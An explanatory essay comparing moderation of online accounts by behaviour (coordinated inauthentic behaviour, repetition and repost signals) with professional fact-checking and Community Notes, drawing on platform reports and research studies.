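# Moderating online accounts by their behaviour instead of fact-checking what they say

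## What it means to moderate behaviour and not truth

Content moderation means writing and enforcing rules about what people may do and say on an online service. Facebook, Reddit or X moderates when it deletes a post, puts a warning on it, shows it to fewer people or closes the account that posted it. François and douek (2021) observe in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* that platforms do much of this work by looking at who is behind a post or how an account behaves, rather than what the post says. Moderation by behaviour is as old as web services and grew out of spam control. Since about 2017 several large platforms have also relied on it against political manipulation, and some researchers prefer it to any method that depends on what accounts say.

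The more familiar answer to manipulation is fact-checking. A fact-checker picks out a claim, compares it with the evidence and publishes a verdict, and a platform may then label the post or limit its spread. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) describes professional fact-checkers as reliable but unable to keep up with how fast users post. In Community Notes, the system on X, users write and rate the notes themselves, and a note appears on a post when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This changes who judges the post, but somebody still has to decide what it claims and whether the claim is true.

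In moderation by behaviour, an inauthentic account is one that misleads others about who runs it or for what purpose. *Briefing for the United States House of Representatives* (Francois and Nimmo, 2019) describes a Twitter account that Russian operators ran while posing as the unofficial outlet of the Republican Party in Tennessee. They had registered it to a Russian mobile number, and it survived three complaints from the real party. An inauthentic account need not be a bot, which is a program that posts automatically. *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017), written by Facebook's security staff, reported that people, not software, ran most of the fake accounts involved in political manipulation on the service. A pseudonym alone does not make an account inauthentic either, since it withholds a name without supplying a false identity. The term's boundaries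 are less clear than this definition suggests, and critics have attacked it for that.

Accounts are coordinated when their actions are more similar than those of independent users would be. Five hundred people who post about a football final in the same minute are reacting to the same event, without a plan. If five hundred accounts share the same obscure link in the same minute, night after night, they probably do have a plan, though it may be an honest one. In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) surveyed 125 papers on the subject and stress that protesters, boycotters and the organisers of the Arab Spring coordinated online, as do the people who run disinformation campaigns.

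Inorganic amplification is visibility that a message gains through fake, automated or deceptively coordinated accounts rather than through independent users' choices. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence-for-hire operation based in Israel that ran main accounts posing as local news sources and activists. It used automated fake accounts solely to comment and so boost the main accounts' reach. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

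### Actors, behaviour and content

*Actors, Behaviors, Content*, a short 2019 paper by Camille François, then at the network-analysis company Graphika, separates the people who knowingly run a covert campaign from the techniques they use and the material they post. François defines deceptive behaviour as any technique, from bot armies to paid engagement, that lets a few people seem to have the impact of many. The paper was added to the record of a House science committee hearing in September 2019. According to Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation*, her scheme has informed the way many of the biggest technology companies deal with disinformation.

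A single campaign usually involves all three. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines, citing coordination and fake accounts. Later analysis of the same material found hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in wheelchairs. Facebook could have acted on that content, but the grounds it chose meant it didn't have to rule on any of the posts.

François also suggests that regulators have concentrated on content because every user can see a post and form an opinion of it, while behaviour across a network is visible mainly to the platform. Rules about content run into speech that human rights law protects, but rules about behaviour require outsiders to trust evidence they cannot inspect. François recommended only that regulators give each dimension due attention. The Transatlantic Working Group, which published her paper, went further in *A 'Disinformation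 ABC' & other strategies to address malevolent speech online* (2019), urging policy makers to concentrate on actors and behaviour and to avoid basing decisions on content. Even if behaviour had received too little attention, it does not follow that rules about behaviour can entirely replace rules about content.

### From spam to coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Moderating messages without considering what they mean is older than social media. On Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web, volunteers cancelled messages that someone had posted too many times. *Current Spam thresholds and guidelines* (Lewis, 1998) set out the consensus that whether to cancel a message depended on a score calculated from the number of copies and the number of groups they reached, regardless of whether the message was an advertisement, an insult or an appeal for a good cause.

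Facebook came to the same principle through its security team. Before the 2016 US election, François and douek write, platforms generally had no clear policy against covert political campaigns and no team responsible for stopping them. In an April 2017 white paper, Weedon and colleagues announced that the security team would expand its work from hacking, malware, spam and scams to attempts to manipulate civic discourse. The team applied its existing methods, looking for patterns of activity, such as repeated posting of the same material or odd jumps in volume, "without assessing account contents". By mid-April Facebook had acted against more than 30,000 fake accounts in France. Weedon and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison with spam fails in one respect. A political operation's sponsor often doesn't need to earn more per message than the message costs, as a spammer does, and is therefore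 harder to deter.

The rule took shape in 2018. That April Facebook judged accounts by who ran them, removing a batch solely because they belonged to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that had targeted American voters. In July the company introduced the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour, or CIB, and in December Gleicher (2018), its head of cybersecurity policy, published a video explaining what it meant and how it differed from "fake news". Financially motivated accounts had pushed the company towards this rule as much as political ones. In October 2018 it removed 559 Pages and 251 accounts, many of which used sensational political stories of any slant to draw readers to websites full of advertising. Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018), in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*, explained that such stories were often indistinguishable from legitimate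 political debate, so the company had to judge the accounts by their behaviour.

*How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, published a year later, gives the fullest statement of the reason for this approach. Gleicher wrote that most of the content manipulation campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political discourse if authentic audiences shared it. The campaigns deceive people about who is speaking and how much support they seem to have. Gleicher gave no figures for "most", so the claim rests on the experience of the company's investigators. If the claim is right, fact-checking will miss a great deal of manipulation, though this doesn't show that behavioural methods will catch it.

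Gleicher added that Facebook acts on behaviour, not on who the actors are. But in the same announcement, Facebook reserved its broadest penalties for foreign and government operations and promised to ban outright any organisation that exists mainly to manipulate. So although behaviour triggered enforcement, the actor's identity still helped determine the penalty.

The definition of CIB has since changed. In 2018 it meant several pages or people jointly deceiving others about their identity or activities. In 2019 Facebook added that fake accounts must be central to the operation. Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy requires that false identities be central and that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also banned misleading people about the popularity of content, which is inorganic amplification almost by definition. The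 policy's current list of prohibited deceptions no longer includes this, but Meta still removes networks that inflate engagement behind false identities, as the Israeli case shows.

Other platforms used different definitions. Twitter's public archive of information operations included only campaigns that the company could attribute to a government or a state-linked actor, and Google never defined its category precisely. By the end of August 2021, Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns and Twitter 38, but the two counts measure different things because the companies' definitions differed so much.

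### How much of a post the method reads

"Behavioural" moderation covers methods that use quite different kinds of information. The narrowest use only metadata: which account acted, when, how often, and whether it was starting a discussion or replying to one. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) tested how well such data can identify trolls. They took the histories of 12,064 Reddit users from 2015 to 2018, including 99 troll accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency, and reduced each history to a sequence of actions and the responses they received. A classifier trained on these sequences scored 94.9%, against 91.2% for one trained on the text of the posts. (The score, macro-F1, accounts for both missed trolls and false alarms, and gives the small group of trolls the same weight as the large group of ordinary users.) With only three actions per user,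 the best action-based method still scored 91.4%, while the text-based one fell to 74.2%. The trolls tended to begin by starting several threads in quick succession, whereas newcomers usually reply to someone else's. The study shows that metadata can be enough to identify trolls, but it covers only one campaign, whose members Reddit had already identified, so it doesn't establish that metadata is generally enough.

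A second grade of method is copy matching, in which software compares two texts, images or links and records that they are the same, without interpreting them. Usenet's cancellers worked this way when they counted "substantively identical" articles, including copies with small changes for each group. The method stays mechanical only while operators post copies or near-copies. The cancellers' examples also included articles "advertising the same service", and someone has to understand two differently worded articles to see that they do this.

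At the third grade, a program classifies a post only by its stance, meaning the position it takes on an issue. The program can record that an account supports a trade agreement without checking whether the account's figures about the agreement are correct. Identifying a stance requires interpretation, which irony and slang make harder, and someone must first decide what the issue is and which positions count as its sides.

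Only the metadata method is strictly content-agnostic, because it never processes the content of posts. Copy matching and stance reading may process the words, but they are truth-agnostic because they don't assess whether the words are true. Companies use these terms more loosely. Meta describes its enforcement as "agnostic of content or ideology", referring to the grounds for removal. Its investigators clearly read the posts, since they translate and summarise them in their 2026 report.

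Metadata can capture repetition, because a log records that an account shared the same item forty times or posted in sixty groups within an hour, though recognising the same paragraph pasted into forty new posts requires copy matching. Metadata doesn't capture a stance shift, which is a change in the position an account takes. If someone supports a ceasefire on Monday and opposes it on Friday, posting at the usual hours to the usual people, the logs for the two days may be identical.

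A change in stance is easily confused with a change in habits. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) represents each account as a string of symbols, some for its actions and some for the content of its posts, and measures how much the string changes from one period to the next. If an account that used to reply to friends starts broadcasting to strangers, the action symbols change, and this can be detected without reading the posts. The change is evidence about how someone uses the service, but not about whether they have changed their mind. A proposal to act against accounts that "change course together" therefore has to specify whether it means a change in habits or in stance.

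### Four cases

Whether an account is genuine and whether its claim is true are separate questions, and crossing them gives four cases.

| Case | Fact-checking | Metadata only | Copy matching | Stance reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, fake accounts | Cannot reach it | Can reach the accounts if their activity is unusual | Can reach them if they reuse material | Can reach them if they take or change positions together |
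| False claim, fake accounts | Reaches the claim, not the accounts | As above | As above | As above |
| False claim, real politician | Reaches the claim | No ground to act | No ground to act | No ground to act |
| True claim, real user | Finds nothing to correct | Should find nothing, but may misfire | Should find nothing, but may misfire | Should find nothing, but may misfire |

The best argument for behavioural moderation is that fake accounts can spread true claims. Meta's 2026 report describes a network run by ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, and a Russian public relations firm. Its work in the United States included promoting authentic Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, while surveying Americans on whether they viewed him positively. A fact-checker would have found ordinary journalism in those articles, but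 Meta could still remove the network because its operators were lying about who they were.

When fake accounts spread a false claim, fact-checking addresses the claim and behavioural moderation addresses the accounts. On 11 September 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread false news of a toxic leak at a chemical plant in Louisiana, backed by videos, a dedicated website and alarming messages to officials and the media. Officials soon recognised the hoax, but François recounts that the platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency had run the accounts. Debunking the story left the people behind it free to write others.

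Behavioural methods can't detect a politician posting a falsehood under their own name, because the account is genuine and one post is enough. If fake accounts boost the post, a platform can remove them, which would correct the impression of popularity but leave the claim itself in place. Critics of Enrique Peña Nieto's 2012 presidential campaign in Mexico accused it of benefiting from such bots, nicknamed "Penabots". Removing fake accounts also leaves a story in circulation once genuine users have taken it up, because most of the accounts sharing it by then are open about who they are. Weedon and colleagues thought this kind of spread was inevitable once operators had drawn attention to stolen emails in 2016.

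That leaves the true claim from a real user, where the right response is to do nothing. A competent fact-checker will leave it alone, but a behavioural system may not, because committed people repeat themselves and organise. Gleicher and Rodriguez acknowledged this problem, calling coordination the bedrock of fundraising campaigns and grassroots organisations. They answered that honest groups are open about who they are, but a timestamp doesn't show that openness. Wrongly flagging a genuine user as a manipulator is a false positive, and fact-checking has no equivalent because it doesn't judge the person.

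Fact-checking and behavioural moderation therefore overlap in only one of the four cases. Using behavioural moderation alongside fact-checking is easy to defend, but a platform that replaces fact-checking with it would leave the politician's falsehood unaddressed, or at least leave it to somebody else.

### The argument in five premises

The case for making that trade rests on five premises.

1. Fact-checking cannot keep pace with what people post. This could be true even if every behavioural method failed.
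2. Manipulation leaves traces that a platform can read without judging truth.
3. Those traces separate manipulators from genuine users. A trace may be real and measurable and still turn up just as often among activists, football fans or people who have lost their jobs and post all day.
4. Acting on the traces reduces harm. For this, the accounts must have been doing damage in the first place, and their operators must not simply return with new ones.
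5. Acting on behaviour is more neutral than ruling on truth, and easier to hold to account. Here the claim is about institutions as much as about software, and it has to survive the fact that the platform holds nearly all the evidence.

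## What fact-checking costs and what it achieves

Most of the evidence that fact-checking cannot keep pace comes from two systems. One is the programme that Facebook, now Meta, launched in 2016, in which independent news organisations check what people post on its services. The other is Community Notes on X, which Meta took as its model when it ended professional fact-checking in the United States in 2025. Both are slow, but for different reasons, and a platform could fix some of these while still judging whether posts are true.

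### How a professional check works

Facebook queues posts for fact-checking when users report them or its own software flags them as suspect, according to CJR's *Five Days of Facebook Fact-Checking* (2020). Popular Information's *The facts about Facebook's fact-checking program* reports that comments such as "I can't believe it!" may be enough to put a post in the queue, and that Facebook shows the post to fewer people while it awaits a verdict. A former employee told Popular Information that the queue was full of accurate posts, so this precaution also suppressed true information.

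Fact-checkers choose for themselves which posts to examine, but Facebook (2020) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that direct speech from politicians was generally not eligible. So the false claims by politicians that behavioural moderation cannot catch mostly escaped Facebook's fact-checkers too.

The journalist researches the claim, picks a rating from Facebook's list and links to an article that explains it. Under Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* guideline, Facebook labels posts rated "False", "Altered" or "Partly False" and shows them to fewer people, while it generally just adds a label to posts rated "Missing Context". An author who disagrees with the rating has to contact the fact-checker. Facebook asked its partners to answer simple corrections within about one business day and harder disputes within a few days.

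Once a fact-checker has ruled on whether a claim is true, copy-matching software searches for other instances of it and gives them the same label. In 2018 Tessa Lyons, a product manager at Facebook, gave the example of a French fact-checker who had debunked the claim that pricking a stroke patient's finger with a needle could save their life. Facebook used that verdict to find more than 1,400 links making the same claim.

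Zuckerberg (2021), in *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, said that a post's future views fell by more than 80% on average after fact-checkers rated it false. He didn't explain how Facebook had calculated this figure, which excludes views from before the rating.

Outside the United States, Meta also penalises accounts that repeatedly post material fact-checkers have rated false or altered, according to its *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*. It ranks all of an offending account's posts lower for 90 days. Offending Pages, groups and websites can no longer advertise or earn money, and Meta stops recommending the Pages and groups to other users. Enforcement has been uneven. CJR cites an NBC investigation that found senior Facebook employees overseeing a process that let some conservative sites have their strikes removed. These penalties resemble behavioural moderation because they respond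 to an account's record, but every strike on that record depends on somebody having judged a claim false.

### Few verdicts, many labels

The usual figure for the programme's capacity is about 300 checks a month in the United States. It comes from Popular Information, which counted 302 checks in January 2020 by asking Facebook's seven American partners for their output and consulting their websites. Lead Stories, which had just grown from two employees to eight, did half of them. PolitiFact did 54, finishing nine within 24 hours of the post and 23 within a week. Facebook had more than 200 million American users at the time, and they posted millions of items a day.

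The American programme produced only 302 checks in January 2020, partly because its budget was small. Facebook paid Lead Stories $359,000 in 2019 and FactCheck.org about $229,600, from which Popular Information estimated that the whole programme cost some $2 million, or 0.003% of the company's revenue. If January 2020 was a typical month, that is roughly $550 a check. The calculation is crude, because the payments and the output come from different years, but at that price ten times as many checks would have cost about $20 million. Zuckerberg's explanation in 2019 was that "there just aren't a lot of fact-checkers". That may have been true, but Facebook could have paid to train more. The January total is therefore better evidence of how much checking Facebook paid for than of how much fact-checkers could do. However, more money would not have made each piece of research much quicker, and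 PolitiFact's delays are the more serious problem.

Matching can turn one fact-checked story into thousands of labels. Facebook put warnings on more than 180 million items that people in the United States saw between 1 March and Election Day 2020, according to AdExchanger and Axios' *Facebook removed 265,000 pieces of content on voter interference* (2020). Zuckerberg repeated the number in his spoken statement to a House hearing in March 2021, according to Rev's *Mark Zuckerberg Opening Statement Transcript*, although his written testimony gave "more than 150 million". This total and the 302 cover different months, so dividing one by the other would not give a sound ratio. Figures for a single month are available from March 2020, when Facebook labelled about 40 million posts about COVID-19 based on 4,000 fact-checked stories, or about 10,000 labels for each story, as BNN Bloomberg (2020)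 reported.

The software still missed many copies. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center took more than 70 claims that Facebook's American partners had debunked in the first five days of October 2020, searched Facebook and Instagram for posts repeating them, and found over 1,100. Fewer than half of these posts were labelled. Only two of 23 copies of one meme about a murdered teenager had a label. In a series of memes listing states without mask rules, changing "WY" to "Wyoming" was enough to avoid one. Because the researchers found the posts through their own searches, their figures can't be used to estimate the share labelled across the whole platform. The findings do show that trivial edits defeated the matching, and CJR adds that some fact-checkers spent their time attaching old verdicts to new copies by hand.

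These numbers don't show what share of misleading posts the programme reached, because nobody knows how many there were. The total number of items posted across Facebook's services, 100 billion a day in 2020, is a poor substitute because most posts make no claim worth checking. Zuckerberg said political posts made up about 6% of what Americans saw in their News Feed. A few hundred verdicts a month could matter if they dealt with the most widely seen falsehoods on the first day, but PolitiFact's record suggests that they usually came too late.

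### The vaccine headlines that nobody flagged

Another well-known finding against fact-checking is that vaccine-sceptical content on Facebook that fact-checkers had not flagged reduced people's intentions to get vaccinated an estimated 46 times more than flagged misinformation did. The estimate comes from a paper in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, summarised in MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). They showed thousands of survey participants the headlines of 130 vaccine stories and measured how each changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links from the first three months of the vaccine rollout, then combined each prediction with the number of Facebook users who had seen the link.

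The difference comes from reach. Flagged items were more persuasive per view but received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Fact-checking may have caused some of that gap, and so reduced the harm, because Facebook demoted what its partners flagged. The estimate also concerns what people intended to do, and it extrapolates from 130 headlines to thousands.

More or faster fact-checkers would not have closed the gap. The most viewed link, with 54.9 million views, was an article from a well-regarded news organisation about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline hinted at a connection, but the article described the cause as uncertain, so a fact-checker would have had no false statement to rate. A behavioural system would have done no better, since the news organisation was real and so, as far as anyone knows, were the readers. The 46-fold estimate is therefore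 a reason to doubt that fact-checking can deal with everything misleading, but it does not support replacing fact-checking with behavioural enforcement.

### What Community Notes does to a post

Community Notes was supposed to remove the shortage of fact-checkers by letting users do the work. Its difficulty is agreement. The system gives each rating a value of 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful, and fits a model to all the ratings on the platform:

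predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The viewpoints are positions on a single scale, which in practice runs roughly from left to right. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive and accounts for the support one would expect from a shared viewpoint. The note's helpfulness score measures the approval that shared viewpoints don't explain. X displays a note if this score reaches 0.40 and the note passes several other tests, one of which excludes notes with a strongly partisan position.

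The calculation also pulls the score of any note with few ratings towards zero. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out that this is equivalent to starting every note with about nine blank ratings. With ten real ratings, the average approval left over after the other terms has to reach 0.76 for the note to appear; with a hundred, 0.44 is enough. Laprevotte rebuilt the scoring system and found 529,847 undisplayed notes that failed only on the helpfulness score. A third of them would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings similar to those they already had. Of those old enough to judge, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

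Most notes therefore stay invisible. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas of all 1.76 million notes that X published in its data between January 2021 and March 2025, which found that more than 90% never reached the public. In an earlier dataset, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) found that 83.3% of notes had never left the status "Needs More Ratings". That figure slightly overstates the failure, because some notes argue that a post is *not* misleading, and X leaves those in the same category however highly people rate them. The share of notes rated helpful has broadly fallen since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). The share is lowest in small languages, at 5.83% for Polish and 6.86% for Dutch, according to *Community Notes* (2025),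 a comparison across languages. A displayed note can also disappear if later ratings go against it, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains.

When a note does appear on a post, it reduces the post's spread. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 that had a proposed note. Notes appeared on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a combination of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted so that it had grown in the same way up to the moment the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, the posts with notes gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than their comparisons.

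Over the post's whole life, those reductions shrink to 11.6% and 5.5%. The two sets of figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared. Notes that appeared soon after posting had the largest effect. Using more recent data, Laprevotte puts the average delay at 26 hours, and cites a median of four days for professional fact-checks during the 2022 American midterm elections. The four days are counted from when a false story first surfaced anywhere, not from a particular post. Community Notes is therefore probably faster than the professionals were, but most of the spread still happens before a note appears.

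A correction might also make the author more careful next time, which would do more good than slowing one post. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) tested this on 19,854 X accounts in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*. They counted each author's posts for four weeks before and after a note appeared, and compared the change with the change for authors whose posts had attracted a note that X never displayed. After a first correction, the difference in the number of posts was −0.1%, with a margin of less than three percentage points either way. Corrected authors also didn't post detectably less misleading material, as judged by a GPT model. The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading beforehand went on to post 10.2% more than comparable accounts, and there was weaker evidence that they posted more misleading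 material too.

This is the best evidence for the view that a platform should act on accounts as well as posts, but it covers only public notes. Chuai and colleagues did not test strikes, lower ranking or loss of income, so their result does not show whether penalties based on fact-checks would have changed the account holders' posting habits.

### When the raters coordinate

Community Notes is also vulnerable to coordinated accounts, the problem behavioural moderation exists to solve, because anyone who runs many accounts can enrol some of them as raters. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters can suppress the helpful notes they target, and other work showing that well-placed accounts can get a note displayed by faking agreement between opposing camps. Most notes are already short of ratings, so a group that wants to hide one only has to keep its score under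 the threshold until other raters lose interest.

X tries to exclude unreliable raters by checking how well their past ratings match the eventual outcomes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that this filter fails, and proposes looking for raters who consistently underrate notes that are later displayed. A sudden drop in displayed notes from one political side might also reveal an attack, but X would need to know which side each note belongs to, and the system's estimate of a note's viewpoint can be inaccurate. With either signal, X would be looking for coordination in ratings much as investigators look for it in posts. A platform that relies on notes therefore needs behavioural enforcement to protect the notes from manipulation, and can't treat the two as alternatives.

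### Meta's switch and the Oversight Board

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced the end of its eight-year partnership with American fact-checkers. Sanders and Catalanello (2025), in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*, report that Zuckerberg cited the political environment after Donald Trump's election and a wish to return to "free expression". By April, Meta had said that when the programme ended it would also stop demoting fact-checked content for people in the United States, apart from certain hoaxes, and stop giving strikes to American accounts that shared it. Fact-checkers in other countries kept their contracts for 2026, reportedly with less money.

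Meta then asked the Oversight Board, the body it created to review its content decisions, which countries to leave out if it took Community Notes abroad. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, found that delays and the small number of published notes "raise serious doubts" about whether notes can meaningfully address misinformation linked to harm. The Board advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict. It also recommended leaving out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, at least until data showed that Meta's safeguards worked, because notes depend on independent raters who act in good faith.

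The Board had grave doubts about notes, but it had not evaluated how well they worked in the United States, and Meta had not asked it to compare them with professional fact-checking. Meta gave it some American figures, including the number of notes published, only in confidence. The opinion is therefore narrower than EFCSN (2026) suggests. EFCSN, the European fact-checkers' network, welcomed it as a finding that notes are inadequate on their own.

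Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)* (2025) pointed out that Meta has no obligation to follow such an opinion. In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta agreed to implement the Board's recommendation "in part". It would consider the proposed criteria and keep the Board informed, but it didn't commit to the six-monthly reports the Board had asked for. Meta added that it still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, and still uses trusted third parties to identify it.

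### Cheaper checks and the price of the alternative

AI has reduced the human work needed to write corrections. Since July 2025, X has let outside developers run programs that propose Community Notes. By September 2026, eight of these programs were writing half of all notes, according to an Indicator report cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Human raters still decide which notes appear.

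AI can write good fact-checking notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a note-writing program on X for three months from November 2025. It searched the web and X, judged whether there was enough evidence for a note, and wrote 1,614 notes. The researchers compared these with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all marked the AI notes helpful more often than the human ones. The advantage was about ten percentage points among centrists and smallest on the right, and it almost disappeared for posts about AI-generated content.

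Yet X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute at least part of this to timing. X shows a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, so where both kinds of note existed, the human one was usually submitted first and collected more ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. Automating the writing doesn't help much while notes are still waiting for ratings, and a large number of new notes may leave fewer raters for each one.

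Laprevotte proposes that X publish a note as soon as its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already displayed. Replayed on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have published 35,945 more notes, and a sample of raters judged them about as helpful as the notes that only X's current system publishes. Notes that both systems publish would typically have appeared less than an hour sooner, a small gain against an average delay of 26 hours. The rule would also weaken security, because requiring many ratings is part of what makes it hard to push a note through with fake accounts. Its safety margin guards by default against only one extra hostile rating, and a coordinated group could supply dozens.

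Behavioural enforcement also takes resources. Investigators have to trace who runs a network, using data that only the platform holds. Zuckerberg told Congress in 2021 that Facebook had more than 35,000 people working on safety and security and had removed over 100 coordinated networks since 2017. He didn't say how many of those people had worked on the networks, so we can't calculate a cost per network from these figures. Popular Information gave a cost for the fact-checks but not for the investigations. A direct comparison would need both costs, and a way to weigh correcting a claim against removing a set of accounts.

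Moderating accounts by their behaviour can take longer than fact-checking. In the Louisiana chemical plant hoax, confirming who ran the accounts took years longer than recognising that the story was false.

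## Repetition as a signal

A platform can count repetition as it happens, before it knows who runs the accounts. But "repetition" covers several kinds of activity, some easier to measure than others.

One form of repetition is a high posting rate. An account may post or share hundreds of times a day, and moderators can detect this from timestamps alone, whether or not the items resemble each other.

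Another form of repetition is posting copies of one text, and detecting it requires comparing messages. Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues (2024) studied 17.3 million messages from 13 Telegram channels and groups in *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram*. Ordinary users often repeated emojis and short phrases but very rarely anything longer than 30 characters, whereas propaganda accounts reused long replies. The researchers labelled some of these accounts by hand, searched for others that had posted the same long messages, and repeated the search with the new accounts' messages until no more accounts turned up. They checked the matches by hand, which was sensible because honest people paste petitions and chain letters. The reused replies also lacked words such as "you" and "yes", because a reply that has to fit any discussion can't address anyone in particular.

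In the remaining two kinds, one account reshares the same post several times, or many accounts each reshare it. The platform can count both without reading the post, since every share carries the post's identification number. But many accounts reshare any popular post, so a high number of accounts alone is not evidence of manipulation. The platform also needs to know something about the accounts, such as whether the same ones keep sharing the same items. Researchers often map this pattern as a network.

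### Why repetition matters even when the claim is true

People tend to judge a statement truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate a list that mixes those statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for the inflated results that small studies tended to report, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a small effect. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

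Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in how repetition affected belief in true and false statements. A platform can therefore expect repetition to affect belief in a claim without knowing whether the claim is true. However, public health slogans benefit from the same effect, so the effect alone doesn't make repetition manipulative.

It also made no reliable difference whether the second statement used the same words or only had the same meaning, although only 16 of the 366 measured effects tested this. If reworded statements persuade as well as exact copies, an operator can easily get around a rule against exact copies.

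Two other results weaken the effect as an argument for replacing fact-checking. The effect was only 0.17 standard deviations for headlines, the material closest to what people see on social media. And when researchers indicated at the first reading that a statement was false, repetition made it slightly *less* believable than a new statement, by 0.18 standard deviations. That average combines several kinds of warning and doesn't adjust for other differences between the studies, but it suggests that a verdict can cancel the effect of repetition if it appears with the claim. Verdicts from fact-checkers and Community Notes seldom appear that early.

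Repetition can also make a post look more popular than it is, because a reader or ranking system may treat the number of shares as the number of people who shared it.

### Counting repeated reposts on X

On X, users can undo a repost and then repost the same post, which may put it back in front of their followers. They can do this as often as they like without writing anything new. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of this practice. The name comes from denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a server with requests. The study covers about 4.43 billion reposts from April 2025 to March 2026, in chains of activity that started from posts X classified as Japanese and drew at least 1,000 reactions.

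The basic unit is a pair made up of one account and one post. Every repost after the first in a pair is a repeat. For each post, the researchers calculated:

repeats = number of reposts − number of different accounts that reposted

repeat ratio = repeats ÷ number of reposts

If four accounts repost a post ten times in total, six of the ten reposts are repeats, a ratio of 0.6. The researchers called an account a repeater of a post only if it had reposted it at least three times, because two might be an accident. At the same ratio of 0.6, the post would have one repeater if one account made seven reposts and the others made one each, but two repeaters if the accounts made three, three, two and two.

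Two further measures describe how the repeaters are organised, and neither uses the text:

- **Seriality** measures habit. An account that has repeated at least 100 different posts is a serial amplifier, and a post's seriality is the share of its repeaters who are serial amplifiers.
- **Synchrony** measures timing. The researchers looked for pairs of accounts that made their first reposts of the same post within 60 seconds of each other, on at least two posts and more often than independent activity would produce. A post's synchrony is the share of its accounts that belong to such a pair and acted together on that post.

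Repeats were rare, appearing in only 0.20% of account–post pairs, but 895,086 posts had at least one repeater. Of the 357,044 accounts that repeated anything, 2.43% were serial amplifiers, and they accounted for 88% of the pairs with three or more reposts. The median gap between consecutive repeats was about nine hours, and only about 6% of gaps were under a minute, so a filter for rapid bursts would have missed nearly all repeats.

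Toya and colleagues classed the accounts that repeated a post as organised if at least three of them, and at least half, were serial amplifiers. They used word lists to check what the posts said, but only after this sorting.

| Who repeated the post | Share of posts with a repeater | Share of repeats | Political or election posts | Giveaways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 72.9% | 7.8% | 18.8% | 7.2% |
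| Several accounts, not organised | 17.6% | 8.9% | 14.2% | 19.8% |
| Organised group | 9.5% | 83.3% | 7.8% | 11.7% |

The last two columns give the share of posts within each row. Counting repeats instead of posts makes the organised groups look much less political. Of their repeats, 98.2% were of posts written entirely in Chinese characters, mostly commercial spam, and 0.4% were of posts that matched the political word lists. Only about a fifth of the repeats of Chinese-character posts matched the word lists for adult content or get-rich offers. The researchers judged the rest to be spam based on a sample, which they did not code systematically.

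The organised groups also changed their timing. In April 2025, accounts acting within the same minute dominated 19.2% of the posts these groups newly took up. From October the figure was below 5%, and the typical gap between repeats moved towards 24 hours. More than half of all the posts in this category had no measurable synchrony. A detector that relied on the 60-second window would have found fewer of these posts over time, even though the repeating continued.

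### Reach mattered more than the number of repeats

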